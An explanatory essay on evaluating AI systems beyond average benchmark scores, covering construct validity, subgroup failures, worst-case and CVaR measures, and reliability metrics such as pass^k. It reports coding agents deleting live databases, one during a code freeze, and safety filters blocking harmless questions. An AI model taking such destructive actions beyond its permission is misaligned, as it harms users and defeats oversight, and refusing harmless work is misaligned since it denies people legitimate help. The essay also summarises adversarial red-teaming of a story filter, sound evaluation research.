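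Desai and colleagues also report that a shared answer format predicts agreement between tests better than a shared concept does, especially when a second language model grades the answers. This evidence is weaker because format and concept overlap heavily in their set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. Every test graded by a language model is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests are graded this way, so the data can hardly separate the effects of format and concept. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, fits their view because it ranks models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

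The best-known example is probably BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons carelessly. BBQ produces both a bias score and an accuracy score, and developers usually report accuracy. Model rankings by accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in OpenAI's release of GPT-5 and in Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

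The correlations and the wording of the items support the conclusion that BBQ accuracy can rise because models are more capable, with no change in their prejudices. They do not quite show that BBQ measures reasoning. The study's own results do not distinguish reasoning tests from knowledge tests, so BBQ accuracy may simply follow general ability. Other bias tests are also a weak standard of comparison, because they agree so little with one another.

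### What the disagreements mean

Desai and colleagues don't conclude that safety tests are badly made. Low agreement between tests can also mean that a concept has several parts. Doctors calculate a newborn's Apgar score by adding up ratings of five signs, including pulse and breathing, and those signs need not correlate for the total to be useful. "Bias" may also combine parts that need not correlate. Their labels are broad as well. "Reasoning", for example, covers arithmetic, legal argument and deciding whether two database entries describe the same product. Benchmark creators often leave their concepts vague, so one can't always tell whether a test measures a concept poorly or people disagree about what the word means.

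Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise or lower scores on nearly everything. The models they studied ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Large models beat small ones on most capability tests across such a range, whatever the tests measure. When they split the models at October 2024, they found eight of their nine main results in both halves, so the findings aren't limited to older models. But each half still includes both very small and very large models.

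Human abilities also correlate with one another, but psychologists can still tell them apart. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends working out a nomological network before writing any test. This is a map of how a concept should relate to simpler tasks and to other concepts. In the leading theory of human abilities, reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. It should correlate with working memory and, on one common view, be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. A benchmark whose scores fit this whole pattern can reasonably be said to measure reasoning.

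The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds the stricter view that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Showing this for reasoning in a language model would require finding the mechanism of reasoning inside the model, and so far researchers have mostly traced much narrower mechanisms, such as how a model does addition. Freiesleben settles for the network of correlations because it doesn't require deciding whether a model "has" reasoning.

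Some studies find models with very high reasoning scores and very poor working memory. Either the tests are bad or the way human abilities are classified does not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is so immature. That is sensible for a new test with known faults, but Desai and colleagues found the same blurring of reasoning and knowledge across many established tests. For those results, the possibility that these models' abilities don't divide along human lines deserves equal weight.

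### Separating ability from model size

One approach is to control for model size in the comparison. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) begins with latent factor models, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. These models resemble the formula with several capabilities in the previous section.

Language models have a parameter count, which has no equivalent in people, and it predicts their scores so well that the first "ability" the method finds is largely a proxy for size. A rival method from computer science, observational scaling laws, compresses the scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict results on other tasks. It does not account for measurement error, so it treats quirks of particular benchmarks as ability.

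Kearns combines the two in the "structured capabilities" model, where size influences the abilities and the abilities produce the scores, with some error. Differences between models of similar size then count for more in determining which tests belong together. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the structured capabilities model fitted better relative to its complexity than the ordinary factor model, and the dominant size-like factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

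This partly achieves the correction that Desai and colleagues leave to future work, which is to subtract the main direction of variation from every benchmark before comparing them. Correcting for model size has the advantage that size is a known quantity, whereas the main direction may include real ability. But it is harder to apply to the leading commercial models, whose developers rarely publish parameter counts. The mathematics also only groups tests together, so a person still has to decide whether "reasoning" is the right word for what the tests in a group share.

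### Prediction without a clear concept

If a score reliably predicts something useful, it can guide decisions even when nobody can say what it measures. Psychologists call this criterion validity. ImageNet is a good example. No definition of "image classification" settles how many dog breeds a fair test should include, yet ImageNet's rankings carried over to other image datasets, which was enough for engineers deciding which algorithm to build on. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment in which six learning algorithms that had driven progress on ImageNet brought similar gains when trained on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset.

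But someone has to check the prediction for each new use. Freiesleben gives the example of picking a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, which makes sense only if models with higher reasoning scores also tend to be better at tax forms. The neural network GraphCast beat a leading physical weather model on several important measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. Energy companies that plan around wind and sunshine also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, but GraphCast gives only a single prediction.

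Bias tests are harder to justify than ImageNet was. A developer who uses BBQ accuracy without a clear concept of bias would need evidence that higher-scoring models make fewer biased decisions about real people. Desai and colleagues had no data on such decisions, and the weak agreement among bias tests gives little reason to assume that any one test would predict them.

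## What an average leaves out: subgroups, severity and worst cases

Even a benchmark that measures the right ability usually reports only a mean score. Two systems with the same mean can fail on different kinds of cases, and one system's failures can do far more harm than the other's.

### Groups that do worse than the average

Suppose a system gets 99% of common cases right and 60% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 5% of the test. Its score is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%. On 1,000 items it makes about 30 errors, 20 of them on the 50 rare cases. Getting every common case right would raise the score by 0.95 points, as much as raising accuracy on the rare cases from 60% to 79%. A developer who watches only the score therefore has no particular reason to work on the rare cases.

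In the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist labelled each person's skin type. The programs were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, but their error rates differed greatly between groups:

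| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Breaking the results down by gender or skin type alone would have hidden part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Poor photographs from some countries could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where picture quality was consistent. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

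The average also depends on who is in the test. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If each program had kept its error rate for each group, Microsoft's accuracy on that mix would have been about 98%, and IBM's about 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru could find the gap because they had labels for every photograph. Often nobody has recorded the group that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects pneumothorax, or air around the lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of rating a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors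 insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal. The same problem can arise without a misleading object in the image. A hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, although the second figure comes from just 38 cases.

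Such groups can be hard to find. Experts can label likely subgroups in advance but may not think of the right ones, and someone who studies the errors afterwards may miss the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a clustering program to group the X-rays by the network's internal representation of them. It produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of pneumothorax cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a second dataset, of limb X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason clustering can fail. Training tends to make a network less sensitive to irrelevant variation between images, so the representation may leave out differences in how a scanner took the images, even if those differences cause errors.

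### Training for the worst group

When developers know the groups, they can train for the one that does worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised

max over groups g of E[L | g]

where E[L | g] is the expected loss within group g. A system that does well by this measure will do at least as well on any mixture of the groups, because the average loss of a mixture cannot exceed the loss of its worst group.

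The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A model trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on the worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

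Changing the objective alone did not improve worst-group accuracy on the celebrity faces. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so training loss is nearly zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this fit, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on the faces. Average accuracy was about one point lower on each than with ordinary training.

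This method requires a group label for every training example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, lists several later methods that need fewer labels. Some give extra weight to examples that are difficult for the network, and others retrain only its last layer. The paper argues that these methods still rely on some way of finding the relevant groups, which medical records often don't provide.

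### The size of the errors

Suppose that systems X and Y each fail 10 of 1,000 tasks, so both score 99%, but their errors differ in severity. X's errors cost 1 unit each. Nine of Y's errors cost 1 unit and the tenth costs 10,000. Their mean costs per task are

X: 10 / 1,000 = 0.01

Y: (9 + 10,000) / 1,000 ≈ 10

Y does about a thousand times as much harm as X. The average harm over the worst 1% of tasks, which here are the ten failures, measures the tail alone. It is 1 for X and 10,009 / 10, or about 1,001, for Y.

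This second measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Its definition starts from the value at risk, VaR_α, which is the smallest threshold that the loss L exceeds with a probability of at most 1 − α. CVaR then averages these thresholds over the tail:

CVaR_α(L) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ VaR_u(L) du, for u from α to 1

For continuous losses, conditional value at risk (CVaR) equals the expected loss among the worst 1 − α of cases. Value at risk alone can miss a catastrophe because it doesn't measure how far losses go beyond its threshold. At α = 99.5%, it is 1 unit for both X and Y. CVaR accounts for the size of the losses beyond the threshold. It equals the ordinary mean when the tail covers all cases and approaches the largest loss as the tail shrinks. For Y, it is already 10,000 when the tail is the worst 0.1% of tasks.

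CVaR is also useful when the subgroups are unknown, because no group that makes up at least 5% of cases can have a higher average loss than the worst 5% of cases. In the example at the start of this section, the overall error rate is 2.95%, so the CVaR for the worst 5% is 2.95 / 5, or 59%. The average score therefore guarantees only that no group of at least that size has an error rate above 59%. The subgroup's actual error rate in the example was 40%.

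Some researchers train systems to minimise CVaR instead of the mean. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this can lower the highest risks but is not designed to make them easier to forecast.

All these calculations need a cost for each error, which benchmarks rarely supply. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made an attempt with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. A language model checked each agent's work for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a missing identity check, and rated the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

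1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But the worst violation on this scale counts only four times as much as the mildest, so an agent that commits a mild violation on 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation on 1%. Rabanser and colleagues recognise the general danger that averaging hides rare catastrophes, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

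The harm an error causes may also depend on things outside the task. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that during a "code freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to the agent's messages, the earlier version could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered the data. On a benchmark, this would have counted as one failed task. The same command would have done far more harm if no copy had been recoverable.

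### Worst cases and high stakes

The worst case is the largest loss over some set S of inputs, groups or runs. It is uninformative for individual items marked only right or wrong, because every system that makes at least one mistake has the same worst case, a wrong answer. It becomes informative when the losses differ in size, or when each case is a whole group or a series of runs. The choice of S also matters a great deal, since a system may handle everything that ordinary users type and still fail on text that an attacker designed.

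Whether the worst case matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers can train it on the new cases before the damage becomes serious. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can be catastrophic before developers have a chance to retrain the system.

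Christiano makes this precise for a series of T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before training can take a given one into account. The goal is for the total loss, relative to a system that does what people want, to grow no faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most proportional to ρk/√T. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and 100 million decisions, this bound is 0.01 units, ignoring a constant factor. If one decision can change the outcome by 10,000 units, the bound rises to 100 units per decision, which makes the guarantee of little use.

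The argument assumes that the training signal measures the right thing. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has no proof. He also thinks low-stakes decisions can be unsafe, because thousands of small decisions that nobody understands could add up to a disaster.

Christiano proposed an early experiment on high-stakes settings to Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes such settings as having both an ordinary measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that must never happen in use. The experiment used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. Given three sentences of fiction, a language model generated a fourth, and a second network,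 the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. Fictional injuries do no harm, and people recognise them easily, which made the filter's mistakes easy to check.

The researchers first trained the filter on ordinary examples, then used adversarial training. This means searching for inputs that a system gets wrong and training it on them. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these descriptions to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter and suggested replacements.

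An ordinary test showed no benefit from the additional training. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original filter and the fully trained one each missed two of these. But contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure in the fully trained filter, averaging 26 minutes with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The random sample was far too small to measure the difference between two very reliable filters, but a deliberate search for failures could detect one.

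The improved filter was still far from preventing every failure. A contractor with the tool could break it in under half an hour, and the researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did when they attacked it themselves. Doubling the time it takes to find a failure also doesn't necessarily halve the failure rate in ordinary use, because most people who write stories aren't trying to fool a filter.

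### When the average is the right criterion

There is a good argument for averages in low-stakes settings. If a system sorts a million customer emails a year and misfiles 1% of them, at a cost of one dollar each, the expected annual cost is $10,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about $100, so the system with the lowest expected loss will almost certainly have the lowest actual cost. A company that accepted twice the expected loss to get a system with a milder worst error would pay about $10,000 more every year for very little benefit.

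This argument supports minimising expected loss, which is different from maximising accuracy. X and Y have the same accuracy, but their expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand. Weighting benchmark errors by severity, as a defender of averages might propose, would reveal this difference only if Y's severe error turned up in the test. Very rare errors usually don't, so estimating their severity takes other methods.

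Even a perfect estimate of expected loss does not show how that loss is distributed across groups. The system with the lowest total loss can still put most of it on one group. In the *Gender Shades* audit, darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each program's errors.

The argument also depends on the average settling quickly as cases are added, which doesn't happen when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few huge losses dominate the total. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance of a loss above x is x^(−a) for x of at least 1. With a = 1.1, the expected loss is 11 units, but halving the typical error in estimating it takes about 2,000 times as many cases, rather than the usual four times as many. With a = 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. Nobody has established which distribution the losses from AI agents follow, but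 their range, from a misfiled email to a deleted company database, suggests a long tail.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because copies of one model share its faults. An update might make a system misfile every email with an attachment on the same day. If errors on any two of the million emails had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the annual cost would rise from $100 to about $10,000, which is as large as the expected cost. The expected cost would not change, but it would no longer be a good prediction of the cost in any one year.

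Finally, an irreversible loss may prevent the later decisions whose gains would have offset it. If every task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankrupting a company, the company has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tasks, however well the other tasks go.

How far an error can be reversed depends partly on the system's surroundings. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes how a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a software supplier to car rental companies, in about nine seconds. The business spent 30 hours in chaos. Its hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In another case, in July of that year, Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database. *«База данных уничтожена.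 Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that backups restored only part of the data.

After the Lemkin incident, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Like Railway's delayed deletion, this brings an agent closer to the low-stakes setting but does not change how often it makes mistakes, so a benchmark score would not reflect the improvement.

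Expected loss can, in principle, account for irreversible harm if that harm is assigned a large enough loss. In practice, the result would depend almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe and the loss assigned to it, and an accuracy score provides neither.

### The cost of considering only the worst case

Optimising only for the worst case can make a system much less accurate overall. Suppose that blurry photographs make up 5% of cases and that no system can get fewer than 29% of them wrong. One system gets 30% of the blurry photographs and 1% of the others wrong, while a second gets 29% and 20% wrong. If we judged the systems only by their worst group, we would choose the second, although its overall error rate is about 20%, compared with about 2.5% for the first system.

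Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against too wide a range of possible populations produces overly pessimistic models, trained for situations that will never occur, so they considered only mixtures of known groups. In the extreme case, a system that refuses every request is useless but has an excellent worst case, provided that refusing does no harm.

The Redwood filter was set cautiously and rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly affected the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality. But a hospital can't replace a patient whose healthy X-ray is wrongly flagged, so rejecting a quarter of healthy X-rays would lead to many unnecessary follow-up examinations.

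Ziegler and colleagues avoid both extremes by asking for good average performance as well as no catastrophes. A weaker and more practical version is to minimise the expected loss subject to a limit on the tail:

minimise E[L] subject to P(catastrophe) ≤ ε

A limit on CVaR could replace the probability. Either way, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that should depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

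## Reliability: succeeding every time, not on average

The aviation target is a claim about reliability, which engineers define as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Accuracy is not measured over a stated period. A score of 90% means about nine in ten attempts succeed, but a company that uses an AI agent to handle refund requests also needs to know whether the agent will keep handling correctly the requests it gets right today.

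In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact system in use. If the prompt, the model or a tool changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI agents don't yet fit the classical definition of reliability. An agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route, which makes "failure" ambiguous, and its users may send it to web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance. Researchers therefore measure reliability more narrowly, as how consistently a system succeeds when they repeat a task or change it slightly.

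### One success in k attempts, or k in k

Suppose an erratic agent has a 0.9 probability of solving each task on each attempt, while a steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 90% accuracy, and running each task once is not enough to distinguish them.

Running each task several times can. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of k attempts. If p is the chance of success on a task and E is the average over tasks, then for independent attempts

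pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

With four attempts, the erratic agent has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The steady agent scores 90% on both. Any system with 90% accuracy has a pass^4 between these two extremes, depending on how much its chance of success varies from task to task.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate four programs and keep one that passes, so pass@4 is the relevant number. A customer whose refund is wrongly refused has no such test and usually gets one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for cases like the customer's.

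Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimates for one task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in 5 runs out of 6, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, which gives a pass^4 of 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

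### The same customer eight times

τ-bench tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the single correct outcome and that the agent stated the required figures.

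The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeated runs show whether the agent reaches the same outcome through different conversations. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, solved 61% of the 115 retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been only 2% if it had a 61% chance of solving each task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. So GPT-4o could do some of the tasks dependably, but many of its successes were partly luck.

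Some failures came from breaking simple rules. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect all the items first. In one conversation GPT-4o exchanged a single item straight away, and the customer could no longer exchange the other. But the automatic check misses some violations. An agent can still pass if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

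Later benchmarks use the same design in different settings. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, where the customer can also operate tools, as in technical support. *CAST* (2026) reports pass^k on τ-trait, a set of 218 tasks with more varied simulated customers.

### Elementary questions, sixteen times

GPT-4o is an old model, and customer service is a fairly complicated job. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on much easier tasks. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 short prompts. One includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original "seed" and three variants that change names, wording or layout but keep the same kind of task.

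Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
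| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. On individual prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by less than half a point, so it nearly always fails the same prompts each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is more erratic, with a gap of 31 points.

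Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because nearly every family has at least one right answer among its 16 attempts. This is a very lenient test of ability, since a model that always solved three prompts in a family and never solved the fourth would pass. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest comes from prompts where its answers varied.

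The prompts that a model never solves tend to be isolated, and failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the rest of its family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four prompts were unrelated, its family pass^4 would be 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant incorrectly in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs for the other three prompts combined. A benchmark with one prompt per task could have made this family look either easy or very hard, depending on which prompt it included.

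About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects. More reasoning before answering helped little with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Other failures came from safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses and lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and refers the question to a person, but it seems fair to count blocking a harmless question as a failure.

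### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. They kept a variant only if at least one model in an enlarged panel of seven got it wrong. The benchmark therefore excludes questions that every panel model always answered correctly. Leading models would almost certainly do better on a random sample of simple questions, though nobody has measured by how much, so an average of 85.8% doesn't mean that they fail on 14% of all families of simple tasks.

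The selection affects the models in the table less than the panel models, because 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the prompts were complete. But new models probably share some weaknesses with their predecessors, which could affect the ranking. Six of the seven panel models were from Google or Anthropic and only one was from OpenAI, so the benchmark may contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude models than for GPT models. This may partly explain OpenAI's lead.

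People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people attempted each seed without tools, and the benchmark includes a family only if at least three of them solved its seed. On those seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models on single attempts. If the errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure family pass^4 for people, so we don't know how people would score on it.

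### Four dimensions of reliability

A system can also be unreliable in ways that right and wrong answers don't reveal. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and divided it into four dimensions with twelve metrics between them:

- Consistency has four metrics. They compare the outcomes of repeated runs, the kinds of action the agent takes, the order of those actions, and the cost.
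- Robustness has three. Each divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. The changes are rephrased instructions, altered data formats and tools that return errors.
- Predictability has three, all based on how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety has two, which are how often the agent obeys the rules and how severe its violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code, and from the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. Results still varied, partly because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change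 which word a model picks.

Outcome consistency over T tasks is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. The formula comes from the variance of a right-or-wrong result, p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p̂ − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

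The steady agent has a consistency of 1, and the erratic agent would average about 0.71 with five runs per task. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so consistency is separate from accuracy but of little use alone. Five runs per task is also a small sample. A task that an agent solves exactly half the time has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and are sometimes lopsided.

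Calibration measures whether confidence matches success. The researchers sort tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence and compute

1 − Σ (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the share the agent got right, and c̄_b is its average confidence. An agent that is 90% confident in a group of tasks but solves only 55% of them has a gap of 0.35 for that group. If the erratic agent always reports 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the number gives no warning of which attempt will fail. That takes discrimination, the tendency to be more confident on successes than on failures. A third metric, the Brier score, reflects both.

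### What improved and what did not

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years the models span, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Calibration improved clearly, most of all in Claude models, although nearly every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Compliance with the rules also improved. Outcome consistency barely improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several did worse when someone rephrased the request.

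The newer models had become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but their discrimination, the ability to identify which questions they would get wrong, stagnated or declined on GAIA. This limits the practical value of good calibration, because a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a human needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a separate, hard constraint. Suppose that safety were a fourth equal part of the score, and that a perfectly safe agent began to commit the most severe kind of violation on 1% of its tasks. Its safety score would fall from 1 to 0.99 and its overall score by 0.0025, which a gain of 0.01 in robustness would cancel out.

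### Whether reliability is more than accuracy

Capable enough models may still not be reliable, so reliability should be measured separately. Outcome consistency, which doesn't have accuracy built in, barely improved. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some support to the opposite view, since ranking its 18 models by accuracy on single attempts gives almost the same order as ranking them by family pass^4, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. But family pass^4 can never exceed accuracy, so the two rankings were always likely to agree.

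Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching. Below that, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Princeton researchers to the US standards agency, makes the same point. Developers can repair or block a fixed set of failing tasks, but they can't do so if different tasks fail on every run.

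The accuracy a job needs also depends on how many successes in a row it requires. A system with 99.9% accuracy has a pass^4 of at least 99.6%, so the objection is nearly right for short series. The objection fails for a series of 1,000, as the bankruptcy example in the previous section showed.

Another objection is that variation can be useful. Someone who asks for ideas doesn't want the same list every time, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that such users should leave consistency out. Variation also makes some errors correctable. With an automatic check and four attempts, the erratic agent solves 99.99% of tasks, while the steady agent stays at 90%. Even without a check, taking the majority answer from five independent runs would raise the erratic agent's accuracy to at least 99.1%. But this works only if the failed attempts do no harm. If an agent has already refunded the wrong amount,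 running it again doesn't reverse the refund. Human review offers similar protection against errors, which is one reason programmers adopted coding assistants long before the assistants were dependable enough to work alone.

Some of the evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is also weak. With 26 tasks and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error can be as large as 9 percentage points, and repeating the same tasks doesn't add new ones. On GAIA's 165 tasks it is at most about 3.6 points, so the lack of progress there is better supported. Errors in the tasks also affect the results, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. They also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and none of their models is newer than May 2026. Kelly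 and colleagues cover more recent models, but only on single questions, so neither study shows how consistent the newest agents are over long tasks.

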